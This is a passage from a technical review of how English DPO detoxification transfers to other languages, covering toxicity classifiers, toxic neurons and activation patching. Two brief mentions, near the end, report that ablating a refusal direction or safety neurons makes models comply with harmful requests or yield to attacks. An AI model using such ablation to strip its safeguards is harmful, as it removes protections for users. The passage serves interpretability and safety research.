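But that can't be the whole reason. Neplenbroek and colleagues measured fluency on harmless sentences, which contained no abuse to avoid, and both Aya models still became less fluent after DPO. Instruction-tuned models also lost fluency in English, so the loss is not specific to transfer between languages.

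Question answering seems to decline less. Li and colleagues gave BLOOM-7.1B three standard tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese, and no score moved by more than 0.7 percentage points. This is only mildly reassuring, because on one of the tests, MMLU, the model scored between 27% and 29%, where guessing would give 25%, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose. The four models in the later study started at 48% to 63% on a multilingual version of MMLU, so losses would have been easier to see. Llama 3.1 Instruct declined only very slightly during DPO. SFT harmed question answering more.

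### Do models become more repetitive?

The two studies seem to disagree about diversity. Li and colleagues found that it fell in most models, with the largest drop in Aya-23. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that it rose after DPO in models including Aya-23, and describe this as surprising.

But Li and colleagues measured how much a model repeats itself, while Neplenbroek and colleagues measured how much it repeats the prompt. Their measure is the share of distinct words in a continuation that did not appear in the prompt. One change can move the two measures in opposite directions. Suppose the prompt is "the door was open" and the model writes two continuations.

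- **Before training**, it writes "the door was open" and "and cold air came in". All nine words are distinct, so the first measure gives 100%. The first continuation has no new words and the second has only new words, so the second measure averages 50%.
- **After training**, it writes "police said on Tuesday" both times. Only four of the eight words are distinct, so the first measure falls to 50%. None of them come from the prompt, so the second rises to 100%.

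Something like this may have happened to Aya 23. Before training, only 22% of the distinct words in its non-English continuations were new, the lowest figure among the seven models. A model that repeats so much of its prompts has much room to improve on the second measure. If DPO then led it to write repeatedly in a news style, its score on the first measure would fall. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also differed in their prompts, continuation lengths and amount of training.

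### What if the model answers in English?

Users would most notice the model switching languages. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' opening example, Llama 3.1 Instruct continues a hostile German prompt with abuse. After English detoxification, it continues the prompt harmlessly, but in English.

This would be a complete success by a toxicity score over all continuations, but a failure by a language-consistency score. It would not show up in the fluency and diversity scores, because the researchers calculated those only from text in the prompt's language. Someone who wanted a German sentence completed would find the model less offensive but also less useful.

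German is one of the eight languages in which Meta trained Llama 3.1 to follow instructions, so a lack of German training doesn't explain the example. Llama 3.1's language consistency fell after DPO, while the two Aya models, trained on 23 languages, kept theirs. Broad multilingual training may protect a model against drifting into English, but two related models are not much evidence.

SFT made the drift worse. It raises the probability of English text only, whereas DPO compares one English text with another and so gives English no direct advantage over German. In keeping with this, human readers found more English phrases in outputs for non-English prompts after SFT than after DPO.

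Switching language doesn't always remove the abuse, either. Given an Italian threat to kill Jews, the original Gemma repeated it in Italian. After SFT on civil comments, it translated the threat into English. After DPO, it continued in Italian with what looked like a headline about antisemitic threats.

### Is the fall in toxicity real?

If models respond to non-English prompts in English, toxicity in other languages might appear to fall only because the models produce less text in those languages. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to rule this out by scoring only the continuations in the prompt's language. Including all continuations changed the scores only slightly. After DPO, Llama 3.1 Instruct scored 0.341 with only the prompt-language continuations and 0.367 with all of them, while Aya 23 scored 0.318 and 0.323.

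This check is weaker than it looks, because the measure uses only the most toxic of 25 continuations. Suppose again that each German continuation has a 2.5% chance of being toxic. The chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is then 47%. If training makes the model write 15 of the 25 in harmless English, that chance falls to 22%, even though the model's German is just as toxic as before. Leaving out the English continuations does not help, since the score still depends on the most toxic of the same 10 German ones. Averaging toxicity over all the German continuations would avoid this problem.

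The two Aya models provide better evidence. Their toxicity fell by about 40% with no loss of language consistency, so, as Neplenbroek and colleagues point out, a shortage of text in the right language is unlikely to explain the drop. However, they measured language consistency on harmless sentences and toxicity on hostile ones, and a model might switch languages more often when the prompt is abusive. It would still take a lot of undetected switching to explain such a large reduction, so most of it is probably real. It is harder to say how much of the reduction is real for Llama 3.1 Instruct.

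### Can a classifier compare languages?

Perspective also tends to overrate the toxicity of German, which complicates the German example. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found this in Twitter conversations and even in randomly chosen Wikipedia summaries. A model that switched from German to English could therefore get a lower toxicity score even if it wrote an exact translation. Scoring only the German continuations avoids this error, because it compares German with German.

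Perspective scores a short text in isolation, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, but the meaning of a continuation often depends on the prompt. One English prompt in the detoxification study was a hate message addressed to Jews. After DPO, Llama 3.1 Instruct continued it by accusing them of having "stolen our heritage" and vowing to take it back. The continuation contains no slur and might look like ordinary political rhetoric on its own, but after that prompt it is plainly antisemitic.

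The classifier can also mistake harmless text for toxic text. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic because they named an identity. A model could therefore lower its toxicity score just by avoiding any mention of gay people. Dan and colleagues warn that current methods can suppress legitimate dialect and identity-related expression, and they want tests to measure how much of this expression survives as well as how much toxicity is removed.

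Translating everything into English before scoring it would put all languages on the same scale. Bell, Sánchez and colleagues tested this in *Translate, then Detect* (2025), using human-written texts in 17 languages, each labelled by people as toxic or not. They measured how reliably each system gave toxic texts higher scores than harmless ones. In 13 of 16 languages, translation followed by an English classifier beat the best original-language classifier trained on a different kind of text from the test data. When the original-language classifier had been trained on the same kind of text, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

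That comparison did not include Perspective. But its developers built it for comments written by people, so model-generated text is also outside its intended use, and translation might well do better. Translation helped most in languages with plenty of data and good machine translation, though, and measurement is weakest in other languages. Safety-trained chat models also sometimes refused to translate the toxic text when Bell and colleagues used them as translators.

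Researchers will need a replacement once Perspective closes. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. They recommend using human labels for new evaluations where possible.

Most of the prompts are translations from English, which also limits the results. Dan and colleagues think the field's most pressing need is better tests built around local cultures.

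### Rely on English, or train in each language?

The case for relying on English is mainly practical. One DPO run on the English pairs took Neplenbroek and colleagues about 12 hours on a single graphics processor, and nobody had to write or translate any abusive text. In the Aya models, the training cut toxicity in 16 other languages by about 40% without making the models switch to English. When Krasnodębska and colleagues trained a Llama model with DPO in 12 languages, it was no less toxic than with English alone.

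Neplenbroek and colleagues nevertheless recommend training in each language, particularly those with little data. Every successful reduction in their study made at least one aspect of the models' writing worse. But they trained only in English, so they did not show that training on German or Korean pairs would avoid this decline.

Direct comparisons between training languages give mixed results. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) supports training on data in the target language. Its models rewrote toxic sentences in Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, and were scored on a combination of civility, preserved meaning and fluency. The model trained on Tatar examples scored 0.56, the one trained on all the available languages 0.54, and the one trained on English 0.48. Rewriting a sentence is a different task from continuing one, but the result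 shows that English training can transfer modestly and still leave room for improvement.

The experiments by Beniwal and colleagues suggest the opposite. They used six languages for both training and testing, and for Aya Expanse, training on a language's own data was never the best way to reduce toxicity in that language. In Arabic, training on Spanish reduced toxicity more than training on Arabic did, and in Russian, training on German reduced it more than training on Russian did. Training on Hindi made the model 12.69 points more toxic in Hindi. But these experiments used SFT on 300 civil sentences, a method that also failed in English, so they are a poor guide to what DPO with Hindi pairs would do.

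A developer could sensibly start with English DPO, then check toxicity, fluency and language consistency separately in each language, and spend money on local data for the languages with poor results. With Aya 23, English pairs may be enough to remove much of the crude abuse in German. With Llama 3.1 Instruct, the developer would also have to keep the model writing in German, and German training pairs are the obvious thing to try.

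## Why would English training change toxic text in other languages?

English training probably changes toxic text in other languages because multilingual models use some of the same internal parts to produce toxic text in different languages. Li and colleagues found 36 neurons in mGPT that seem to help it write toxic text in many languages, and suppressing them cut its average toxicity across 17 languages by four fifths. But later experiments in English suggest that DPO works mainly through small changes spread over the whole network. Both findings can be true, and it is still unclear which parts of a model cause English training to affect its output in languages such as Korean or Arabic.

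### How neurons make a word more likely

A language model represents each token as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. GPT-2 Medium, which appears in much of this research, uses 1,024 numbers per token and passes the vector through 24 layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the residual stream with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and gives closer matches a higher probability.

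A feed-forward layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron has a key vector, which decides when it activates, and a value vector, which decides what it adds to the residual stream. For an incoming vector x, the layer's output is

output = Σ σ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value vectors of neuron i, and Σ means adding up over all the neurons. The dot product x · kᵢ multiplies the two vectors number by number and totals the results, so it is large when x points in the same direction as the key. The function σ (not the same one as in the DPO formula) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into zero or something close to it. This gives the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies each value vector by its neuron's activation and adds up the results. Many models also include constant "bias" terms, which appear in the version of the formula in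 *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. The first is positive for English and negative for Spanish, and the second measures how abusive the text is. After a hostile English prompt the stream is (1, 2), and after the same prompt in Spanish it is (−1, 2). One neuron has the key vector (0, 1) and the value vector (0, 0.5). The key vector's dot product with the English stream is 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, and with the Spanish stream it is also 2. In both cases the neuron adds 2 × (0, 0.5) = (0, 1), so the streams become (1, 3) and (−1, 3).

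The vocabulary has four words, and each word's score is its dot product with the stream:

| Word | Its vector | Prompt | Score without the neuron | Score with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | (1, 1) | English | 3 | 4 |
| friend | (1, −1) | English | −1 | −2 |
| idiota | (−1, 1) | Spanish | 3 | 4 |
| amigo | (−1, −1) | Spanish | −1 | −2 |

A word's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. The neuron widens the gap between the scores of the insult and the friendly word from 4 to 6, which multiplies the insult's probability relative to the friendly word's by e², or about 7.4. The effect is the same in both languages. If training only on English text stopped the neuron from activating, Spanish insults would become less likely too.

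Real neurons are less tidy, but many respond to recognizable patterns. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, took 160 random neurons from a 16-layer English model and collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every neuron, such as text about television shows or text that breaks off partway through a range of times. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's value vector promoted most was the next word in that neuron's strongest example about 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for a random guess.

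Single neurons rarely determine a layer's output on their own, though. A typical piece of text activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases, the word that the layer promoted most was not the top word of any single neuron. A neuron that promotes insults may therefore be only a small part of why a model writes one.

### Toxic neurons in an English model

Lee and colleagues first looked for toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium, then studied how DPO affected them. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the residual stream along which toxic and civil comments differ. They compared this direction with every value vector in the model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The 128 closest value vectors included one that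 promoted swear words and others that promoted "idiots" or "disgrace".

Subtracting a scaled copy of one of these value vectors from the last layer lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, about three fifths of the drop that DPO achieved. DPO barely changed the toxic neurons, but they activated less afterward. Each set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO.

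Lee and colleagues explain this by an "offset", in which many tiny weight changes in earlier layers add up and move the residual stream away from the regions where the toxic keys respond. In the invented example, training might leave the neuron's key and value unchanged but lower the second number in the stream from 2 to 0.5 before the stream reaches the neuron.

Multiplying the key vectors of only seven toxic neurons by 10 after training made those neurons respond to much weaker signals, and the toxicity score rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. So DPO had not removed the model's ability to write abuse.

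### Are the toxic neurons multilingual?

Li and colleagues applied the same approach to mGPT, which has 24 layers of 8,192 neurons each, or 196,608 in total. They trained their probe only on English comments. It correctly classified 94% of the held-out validation comments, but only about a tenth of the comments in the dataset were toxic, so a classifier that labelled every comment civil would have been right about 90% of the time. A better measure is how often the probe would rank a random toxic comment above a random civil one, which was about 86% of the time on a separate test set.

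Li and colleagues picked the 100 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. A neuron with a toxic value vector has no effect unless it activates, so they gave mGPT the English prompts from RTP-LX and measured the neurons' activations over the next 20 tokens. Thirty-six neurons had positive average activations, and the researchers call these the "actual sources of toxicity".

To see what the 36 neurons promote, the researchers compared each neuron's value vector with the vectors of all the tokens in mGPT's vocabulary and listed the 30 best matches. At least two of the neurons group words by topic rather than by language. One promotes words for sex and pornography in English, Malay, Spanish, Russian and Arabic, among other languages. Another promotes "propaganda", "corrupt" and "fraud" along with "Politiker", German for "politician", and a fragment of the Russian word for propaganda.

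But many of the 36 neurons are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues assigned no toxic theme to 16 of them, including one that mostly promotes single capital letters and another that promotes word endings. Some of the labels also overstate how toxic the promoted words are. A neuron labelled "sexual content" mainly promotes words such as "girl", "women" and "feminine" in about ten languages. Suppressing it might make a model less likely to write obscene text, but also less likely to mention women.

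### What happens when researchers suppress them?

The word lists show which words the neurons could promote, but not whether the neurons affect what mGPT writes. To test that, Li and colleagues added a fixed amount to the neurons' activations while mGPT was writing.

The researchers first raised the activations of four sex-related neurons by 5 and had the model complete "I want to" in several languages. In French, the model had originally written that it wanted to be a good man, but with the neurons turned up, it wrote about wanting casual sex with a woman. The Spanish and Chinese completions also turned sexual.

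Next, Li and colleagues lowered the activations of all 36 neurons and measured toxicity in 17 languages. Average toxicity fell by 82%, from 0.175 to 0.032, even though they had changed fewer than one neuron in 5,000 and had chosen those neurons using English data alone. The model always chose the most probable next token in this test, so these scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

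Li and colleagues do not report the effect of suppressing 36 random neurons, or whether the text was still fluent after they suppressed the toxic ones. Changing almost any group of neurons enough might garble the text, and garbled text gets low toxicity scores. The first test makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because turning neurons up produced readable text on a predictable subject. But that test involved only four neurons and a handful of examples.

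Finally, they compared activations before and after English DPO. Before training, the 36 neurons had positive average activations in many of the languages. Afterwards, their activations had fallen in all 17.

### What "dual multilinguality" means

Li and colleagues sum up these results as the "dual multilinguality" of feed-forward layers. The claim has two parts:

- **Value vectors are multilingual.** They promote toxic words for the same concept in several languages.
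- **Key vectors are multilingual.** They respond to prompts in different languages that tend to draw toxic continuations.

A neuron needs both properties to carry an improvement from English into another language. If its key responded only to English, turning the neuron down would have no effect on a Spanish prompt. If its value promoted only English insults, the neuron might respond to a Spanish prompt but would have little influence on the Spanish words the model produces.

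The evidence for this claim is reasonably good for some of the 36 neurons, though all of it comes from mGPT. Li and colleagues also claim that English DPO reduces toxicity in other languages because it suppresses these neurons, but the experiments support this second claim much less well.

The fall in activations after DPO is consistent with Li and colleagues' explanation, but it could also be a result of the fall in toxicity rather than its cause. They measured activations while the model was generating its next 20 tokens, and the activations at each step depend partly on the tokens already generated. If some other change had led the model to continue a hostile Spanish prompt with a news report, the text would contain less abuse to activate the toxic neurons, and their activations would fall anyway.

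The suppression experiment doesn't settle this either. It shows that strongly suppressing the 36 neurons reduces toxicity, but DPO may not have suppressed them as strongly, and it changed many other neurons at the same time. The evidence still lacks a measure of how much of the improvement comes from DPO's own changes to the toxic neurons.

### How much of DPO's effect do toxic neurons explain?

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured this in four models, but only in English. They trained GPT-2 Medium, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B on the English pairs that Li and colleagues had used. In each model, they identified the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to a toxicity probe. They then used activation patching, which replaces chosen activations in one version of a model with those from another.

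They set the 256 neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO, without changing the model's weights. If DPO worked mainly by reducing the activity of toxic neurons, the patched model should have produced almost as little toxic text as the DPO-trained one. But patching reproduced only 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

They also tried a stricter definition, counting a neuron as toxic only if at least one of its ten most promoted tokens was a swear word, a slur or something similar. This left 3 to 59 neurons per model. Patching them reproduced 20% of the effect in GPT-2 and no more than 2% in the other models.

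The 256 neurons still contribute more than 50 times their proportional share, since they make up about 0.06% of Llama's neurons and account for 3% of the effect. But there are so few of them that nearly all of the effect must come from elsewhere.

### Where does the rest of the effect come from?

DPO changes the activations of neurons throughout the network, mostly by small amounts. Yang and colleagues used the probe to calculate whether each neuron pushed the residual stream more or less towards toxicity after training. Depending on the model, 52% to 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity, and the rest pushed more. The overall effect is therefore the difference between these two large, opposing sets of changes.

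They divided the neurons that helped into four groups. Activations can be slightly negative, which matters for this division. The function σ in these models turns −1 into about −0.16 or −0.27, not zero. A negative activation reverses a value vector's effect, so a neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity adds a little toxicity when its activation is negative. About half of the neurons in the three larger models have negative average activations, as do 87% in GPT-2.

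| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Effect before DPO | What DPO changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Adds toxicity | Activation falls, so the neuron adds less |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Removes a little toxicity | Activation becomes more negative, so the neuron removes more |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Removes toxicity | Activation rises, so the neuron removes more |
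| Away from toxicity | Negative | Adds a little toxicity | Activation rises towards zero, so the neuron adds less |

Patching all four groups reproduced most or all of the improvement. The toxicity scores below come from Detoxify, a different classifier from Perspective.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | Four groups' share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
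| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 117% |

The share can exceed 100% because the four groups leave out the neurons that DPO moved in the wrong direction. When Yang and colleagues patched only those neurons, every model became more toxic than it was before DPO.

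The first group in the table is the closest to the original idea of toxic neurons, because its neurons were actively adding toxicity. In Llama, patching all of the group's neurons, about 61,000, lowered the toxicity score only from 0.496 to 0.488. In GPT-2, patching the same group reproduced 41% of DPO's effect. The toxic-neuron explanation therefore fits GPT-2, the model in which Lee and colleagues developed it, better than it fits the other models.

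### How strong is the case for the four groups?

The evidence that toxic neurons explain little of DPO's effect in the larger models is stronger than the evidence for the four-group account. Yang and colleagues chose the groups by selecting neurons whose changes reduced toxicity. Since DPO hardly changes the value vectors, a neuron that points towards toxicity can reduce it only if its activation falls, and one that points away only if its activation rises. The pattern in the last column of the group table therefore follows almost automatically from how they defined the groups. Any disturbance to a network, even a random one, would produce four groups with the same pattern.

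Yang and colleagues describe the shifts in activation as largely random. The size and direction of a neuron's shift had almost no correlation with how closely its value vector matched the probe (0.001 to 0.004). A weak tendency can still add up over hundreds of thousands of neurons, and something must have added up, because DPO made the models much less toxic. But patching in the helpful half of the changes from training on an unrelated subject might also reduce toxicity. Testing this would show how much of the result is specific to DPO.

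A second experiment is more convincing because it doesn't use the trained model. Yang and colleagues defined the groups of neurons without reference to DPO, then selected the 55% in each group most closely aligned with the probe's direction. They changed each selected neuron's activation by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, bringing Llama's score to 0.241 and Mistral's to 0.125. One drawback was that the text overlapped slightly less with the expected continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The experiment shows that small changes to many neurons can reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

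### Can both explanations be right?

The results from Li and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the methods measure different things. Forced suppression tests whether a group of neurons can control toxicity, while activation patching measures how much of DPO's effect comes from the changes DPO made to that group.

Suppose a toxic neuron has an activation of 2 before DPO and 1.8 afterwards, and its value vector adds 0.5 units of toxicity per unit of activation. Patching lowers the activation by 0.2 and removes 0.1 units of toxicity. Forced suppression might lower the activation by 5 and remove 2.5 units. The neuron would look nearly irrelevant in the first experiment and very important in the second, but the two results are consistent.

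A few neurons can strongly influence a model's toxicity without being the main way DPO reduces it. In GPT-2, Lee and colleagues lowered toxicity considerably by subtracting a single toxic value vector, and they reversed DPO by amplifying seven key vectors. Yet in the same model and language, setting 256 toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations reproduced only a quarter of DPO's effect.

Yang and colleagues present their work as a correction to Lee and colleagues, but the two groups disagree mainly about how the offset reduces toxicity. Lee and colleagues had already described the offset as spread over many neurons in earlier layers, and thought it worked by keeping the residual stream away from the toxic neurons. The patching results suggest that this accounts for only part of the improvement, and that most of the improvement comes directly from the many small changes.

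Nobody seems to have published the equivalent figure for mGPT. It might be closer to GPT-2's 24% than to Gemma's 2.5%, since mGPT uses the same activation function as GPT-2 and its toxic neurons may play a similar role. Even if the figure were about 24%, most of the improvement in mGPT's Spanish or Korean text would need another explanation.

### Would a widespread shift also cross languages?

English training could change toxic text in other languages if toxicity has roughly the same direction in the residual stream across languages, and if the weight changes produce a similar shift whatever the input language.

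The mathematics of DPO gives some reason to expect this. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, show what happens when a model has to choose between two possible next tokens. If h is the final residual stream and u is a token's vector in the vocabulary, then

ln p(preferred) − ln p(rejected) = h · (u of preferred − u of rejected)

Everything else in the probability formula is the same for both tokens and cancels, so the quickest way to favor the preferred token is to move h along the difference between the two vectors. In the invented four-word model, the difference between "friend" and "idiot" is (1, −1) − (1, 1), or (0, −2). The first number, which stands for language, is zero because both words are English. Moving h along this difference therefore only pushes it away from abuse, which would make "idiota" less likely in Spanish as well.

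Real models may not separate language and abuse so neatly. Jafari and colleagues point out that each pair of tokens has its own difference vector, and the formula does not guarantee that these vectors share a direction. Assuming that they do is a further approximation, though a plausible one for the pairs from Lee and colleagues, which differ mainly in how abusive they are.

The way DPO produced the offset in GPT-2 is another reason to expect transfer. Lee and colleagues found that the offset came largely from changes to the value vectors of inactive neurons, whose activations were slightly negative. Suppose 50 such neurons each have an activation of −0.1 on hostile English text, and training shifts each neuron's value vector by 0.2 towards toxicity. Because the activations are negative, each neuron now removes 0.02 units of toxicity, and together they remove 1 unit. If the same neurons are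 about as inactive on Spanish text, they remove about 1 unit there too, so the offset works almost like a constant that the model adds to every input.

The same arithmetic shows how transfer could fail. Some neurons that are inactive in English may be active in Spanish. If one of them has an activation of 2 on Spanish text, the change to its value vector adds 0.4 units of toxicity instead of removing 0.02. Three such neurons would add more toxicity than the other 47 remove. No experiment appears to have tested this, and it would apply less to the larger models, in which only about half the neurons have negative activations.

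### Is there a shared direction for toxicity?

Models seem to represent toxicity in partly the same way across languages, but the overlap is uneven. The broadest evidence comes from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which examined two Qwen3 models in 13 languages. It used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each language, the researchers looked for features that appeared much more often in toxic texts than in civil ones.

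The toxic features for different languages overlapped most in the models' middle layers, and more between European languages than between distant ones. Features found in English also identified toxic text well in Russian and French, but did worse in Arabic and Chinese and worst in Amharic. The larger model did better and was more consistent. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) found a similar pattern in five languages, where English features detected toxicity moderately less well than features found in the language itself.

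This fits the results for mGPT, where English DPO reduced toxicity more in Spanish and Dutch than in Hindi and Korean. The reduction tended to be larger in languages whose sentences the model represented more like English ones. But the detection experiments only show that a feature is present when the text is toxic, not that DPO changes the shared features or that changing them would make the model's output less toxic.

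There may also be more than one toxic direction. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) reports several distinct ones in GPT-2. Yang and colleagues split toxicity in GPT-2 into three directions, roughly corresponding to obscenities, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of these directions and away from it on another. If some directions are shared across languages more than others, English training might reduce sexual content in Korean but leave insults that depend on Korean culture almost unchanged, a difference that an average toxicity score would hide.

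Work on refusal gives a partial parallel. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that removing a refusal direction identified in English made models comply with harmful requests in other languages too. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes the wider evidence as mixed, with one study finding that an English refusal signal was only weakly preserved in four African languages.

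### What experiment would decide it?

The most direct test would repeat the patching experiment in several languages. For example, researchers could give hostile Korean prompts to mGPT before and after English DPO. They would then set the 36 toxic neurons in the original model to their post-DPO activations on Korean text and measure how much of the drop in Korean toxicity this reproduced.

If it reproduced most of the drop, Li and colleagues' explanation would be right for Korean. If it reproduced only a few percent, as happened with Llama in English, the 36 neurons would be multilingual but not the main reason for the transfer.

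A second step would test whether a widespread shift is shared between languages. Researchers would choose the helpful neurons using English data alone, record how much DPO changed each one's activation on English text, and apply the same changes while the original model wrote Korean. If toxicity fell by about as much as it did after DPO, the same shift would work in both languages. If it fell only when researchers used changes measured on Korean text, English training would be reducing Korean toxicity by a partly different mechanism.

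The experiment would need two checks that existing experiments lack. Patching equally large changes into random neurons would show whether the choice of neurons matters, and measuring fluency and language consistency would show whether the model was still writing proper Korean. Returning the 36 neurons in the trained model to their original activations would also help. If the model's output stayed non-toxic, DPO's effect would not depend on suppressing those neurons.

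No experiment of this kind on toxicity appears to have been published by early December 2026. The nearest is *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), which identified neurons that support safe behaviour in English and in another language with fewer resources. Switching these neurons off made attacks on the model succeed much more often in the other languages. *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) ran a similar experiment on factual knowledge. Switching off 3,000 neurons found with English prompts lowered accuracy on the same kind of fact in nearly all of the five other languages.

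Both experiments show that neurons found with the help of English can matter in other languages. But switching neurons off is a form of forced suppression, so like the experiment on mGPT, it shows what a model relies on without showing what English training changed.

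## Which languages benefit least, and can this be predicted?

When Li and colleagues trained mGPT with English DPO, the Romance and Germanic languages benefited most, and Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech benefited least. They could predict much of this pattern from how similarly mGPT represents English sentences and their translations. But similar predictions failed for several newer models, and the tests included no low-resource languages, where a prediction would be most useful.

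### The spread inside the averages

English DPO cut mGPT's expected maximum toxicity by 69% on average across the 17 languages. The percentage drop was largest in Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, French, Dutch, German and Swedish. It was smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, though toxicity fell in those languages too. The pattern was similar for BLOOM and Llama 2.

Li and colleagues say the four languages benefit least because they differ more from English and had the fewest training tokens of the 17 languages in mGPT's pretraining. Either factor could leave the model's representations of a language less aligned with those of English. A hostile Korean prompt might then activate different neurons from the ones that English training had made less active.

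### How bilingual sentence retrieval works

Bilingual sentence retrieval measures this alignment. Researchers run the same sentences through a model in English and in another language, and record the model's representation of each sentence at each layer. For every non-English sentence, they find the English sentence with the closest representation. A layer's accuracy is the share of non-English sentences matched to their correct translation, and the language's score is the average accuracy over all layers.

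Suppose there are three Korean sentences, and the researchers measure closeness by cosine similarity. At one layer, the similarities might be:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean 1 | **0.80** | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Korean 2 | **0.70** | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Korean 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.75** |

The closest match in each row is in bold. Korean 1 and Korean 3 match their own translations, but Korean 2 is closer to English 1 than to English 2, so the accuracy at this layer is two out of three, or 67%. If the model had one other layer and all three sentences matched there, Korean's score would be 83%.

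Li and colleagues did this with 200 toxic prompts from RTP-LX available in all the languages, so random guessing would score 0.5%. They then compared each language's score with its percentage drop in expected maximum toxicity. For mGPT, the correlation (r) was 0.73, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least that strong would appear less than 1% of the time. The correlation was 0.78 for Llama 2, 0.66 for the larger BLOOM model and 0.59 for the smaller one. They did not report it for Llama 3 or Aya-23.

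These correlations are strong, but with so few languages, the true correlation for mGPT could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. Even if it is 0.73, predicting each language's drop from its retrieval score would still give typical errors about two thirds as large as those from guessing the average drop for every language.

### A wider test with other features

Neplenbroek and colleagues tested more possible predictors in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*. They used their four instruction-tuned models and the base versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1. For each language, they measured:

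- **Share of web text**, the language's percentage of a 2024 release of Common Crawl. They used this because most developers don't disclose their training data.
- **Sentence similarity**, the average cosine similarity between the model's representations of sentences in that language and in English.
- **Subword overlap**, the number of distinct tokens that appear in both languages divided by the number that appear in either. If an English text uses 8 distinct tokens and its Dutch translation uses 7, with 3 in common, the overlap is 3/12, or 0.25.
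- **Typology**, meaning similarity to English in language family, geographical location and syntax, according to a linguistic database.

They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings instead of exact values. The table reverses the paper's signs, so a positive number means that languages with more of the feature became less toxic.

| Model | Web text | Sentence similarity | Subword overlap | Family | Location | Syntax |
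|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.44 | −0.08 | −0.14 | 0.19 | −0.15 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Aya 23 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Aya Expanse | −0.04 | −0.47 | −0.24 | 0.30 | −0.06 | −0.13 |

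A language's share of web text was the most consistent predictor outside the Aya models. The paper's text puts all four Gemma and Llama correlations between 0.4 and 0.6, but its table gives 0.30 for the instruction-tuned Gemma.

For the two Aya models, web text predicted almost nothing. Each language's share of the Aya Collection, which the developers used for instruction tuning, did no better, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.08. This may be because more text makes little difference once a model has seen enough of a language. The developers deliberately trained these models on 23 languages, including every language in the toxicity test except Swedish.

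Sentence similarity predicted detoxification less well than Li and colleagues' results would suggest. Neplenbroek and colleagues say that it was predictive for both Gemma models, but the relationship was strong only for the base version. It was weaker for the instruction-tuned version (0.22) than for Aya 23 (0.28), where they don't count similarity as a successful predictor. For Aya Expanse, the relationship was reversed, and languages that the model represented more like English tended to improve less.

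Neplenbroek and colleagues also describe the web-text correlations outside the Aya models as statistically significant (p < 0.01). But with one data point per language, a correlation across 16 languages would have to exceed about 0.6 to be significant at that level. The calculation presumably used several data points per language, such as individual prompts. Extra prompts in Korean make the Korean figure more precise without adding another language to the comparison.

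### Do the two studies really disagree?

The studies disagree less than it seems, because they measured alignment differently. Retrieval accuracy measures how often a sentence is closer to its own translation than to other sentences, while average similarity measures only how close sentences are to their translations.

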